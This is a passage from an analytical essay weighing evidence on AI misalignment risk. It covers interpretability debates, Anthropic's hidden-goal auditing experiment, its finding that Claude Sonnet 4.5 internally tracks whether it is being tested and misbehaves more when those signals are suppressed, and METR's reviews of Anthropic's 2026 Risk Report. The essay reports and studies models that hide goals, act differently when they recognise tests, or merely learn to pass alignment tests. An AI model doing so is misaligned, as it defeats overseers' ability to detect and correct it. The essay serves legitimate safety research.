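Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests get high scores. The probe also uses the model's internals, so the comparison is evidence against one way of reading a network and for a simpler one. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer methods of that kind and recommend representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he is not a neutral judge.

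One can fairly object that counting from 2015 makes progress look too slow, since for much of the decade few people worked on the subject, mostly with image classifiers, and researchers have only recently begun studying large language models. But that doesn't excuse the misleading maps. As soon as researchers had the maps, they could have run the easy check of randomizing a network's layers to see whether its explanation changed.

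Supporters were much more hopeful in 2025. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were increasing fast. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from many of the leading groups, set out the problems that remained. In an essay that April, Amodei predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

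Hendrycks and Hiscott's list doesn't include a March 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, in some cases using sparse autoencoders. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals, but it also lacked the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

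Results since then have been useful but modest. In September 2025 Anthropic reported finding internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracked whether the model took a situation to be a test. When researchers suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, a result ordinary tests could not have shown. Three months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from complete reverse-engineering to whatever methods helped with a specific safety problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says the mood of 2024 and 2025 was "confused and miserable" because methods that had worked on artificially simple models had stopped giving clear answers.

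Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have been mostly right about complete explanations but too dismissive of partial ones. The field's age does little to settle either question. A team that drops a method after a fair comparison with a linear probe has learned something, regardless of the method's age.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have no reliable way to read a model's goals, so they have to argue from tests and past experience that their models are safe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend, was "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post about the report, points out that the company's previous rating was "very low".

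A central claim in the report is that none of the models covered has a severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic calls such misalignment very unlikely, but bases this on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments concern its earlier models, its experience of deliberately training misaligned models, the training of the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

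Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10% suspicion of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 9, and each argument cuts the odds by a factor of three. Four independent arguments cut the odds by a factor of 81, reducing the suspicion to about 0.1%. But if all four depend on models behaving the same whether or not they recognize a test, together they may lower the suspicion little more than one would, to nearly 4%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, had doubted for the same reason that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

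Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

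METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The low risk, like the software record Leveson described, depended on a limit that was likely to change. Anthropic could not use the same argument for a much more capable model, even if its methods stayed the same and it made no new mistakes.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. METR had much better access for its November work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier version of the section did not adequately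 support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Better access did not give the public better evidence. Anthropic said it had redacted key evidence from METR's companion study of the company's research speed because the details could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, and one that boiler inspectors did not have, since their accident records did not help anyone build a more dangerous boiler. But the redaction also keeps outsiders from learning how to improve the next assessment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and points out that it has no settled methods. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, Cotra writes, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

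### What would count as enough

These disputes are about evidence, so a new result could settle them, but the field's age can't. For safety tests, a company could get such a result by training hidden problems into many models and asking evaluators who don't know the answers to find them. By the formula for clean runs, evaluators who found all of 30 planted problems could still be missing about 10% of such problems, and they would need to find all of 300 to bring this down to 1%. Such a test would answer METR's doubt about whether the methods can detect a higher risk, provided that the planted problems resemble real ones.

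Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept that proviso, because they expect a superhuman system to hide its goals better than any model people can practise on. To satisfy them, researchers would need to understand such a system well enough to predict its behaviour before giving it any power. Barnett and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who warn of the danger. Their complaint implies that they would take the danger more seriously if its proponents predicted specific failures in models people can test, and those failures then occurred.

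Going by their criticisms, Hendrycks and Hiscott should change their minds about interpretability if a mechanistic method beat simple baselines at a safety task on a leading model and still worked on unfamiliar inputs. Amodei, a supporter, aims for interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. If Anthropic misses that goal, it can reasonably ask for more time only if its tools have been finding a growing share of the problems that other people plant in models as a test.
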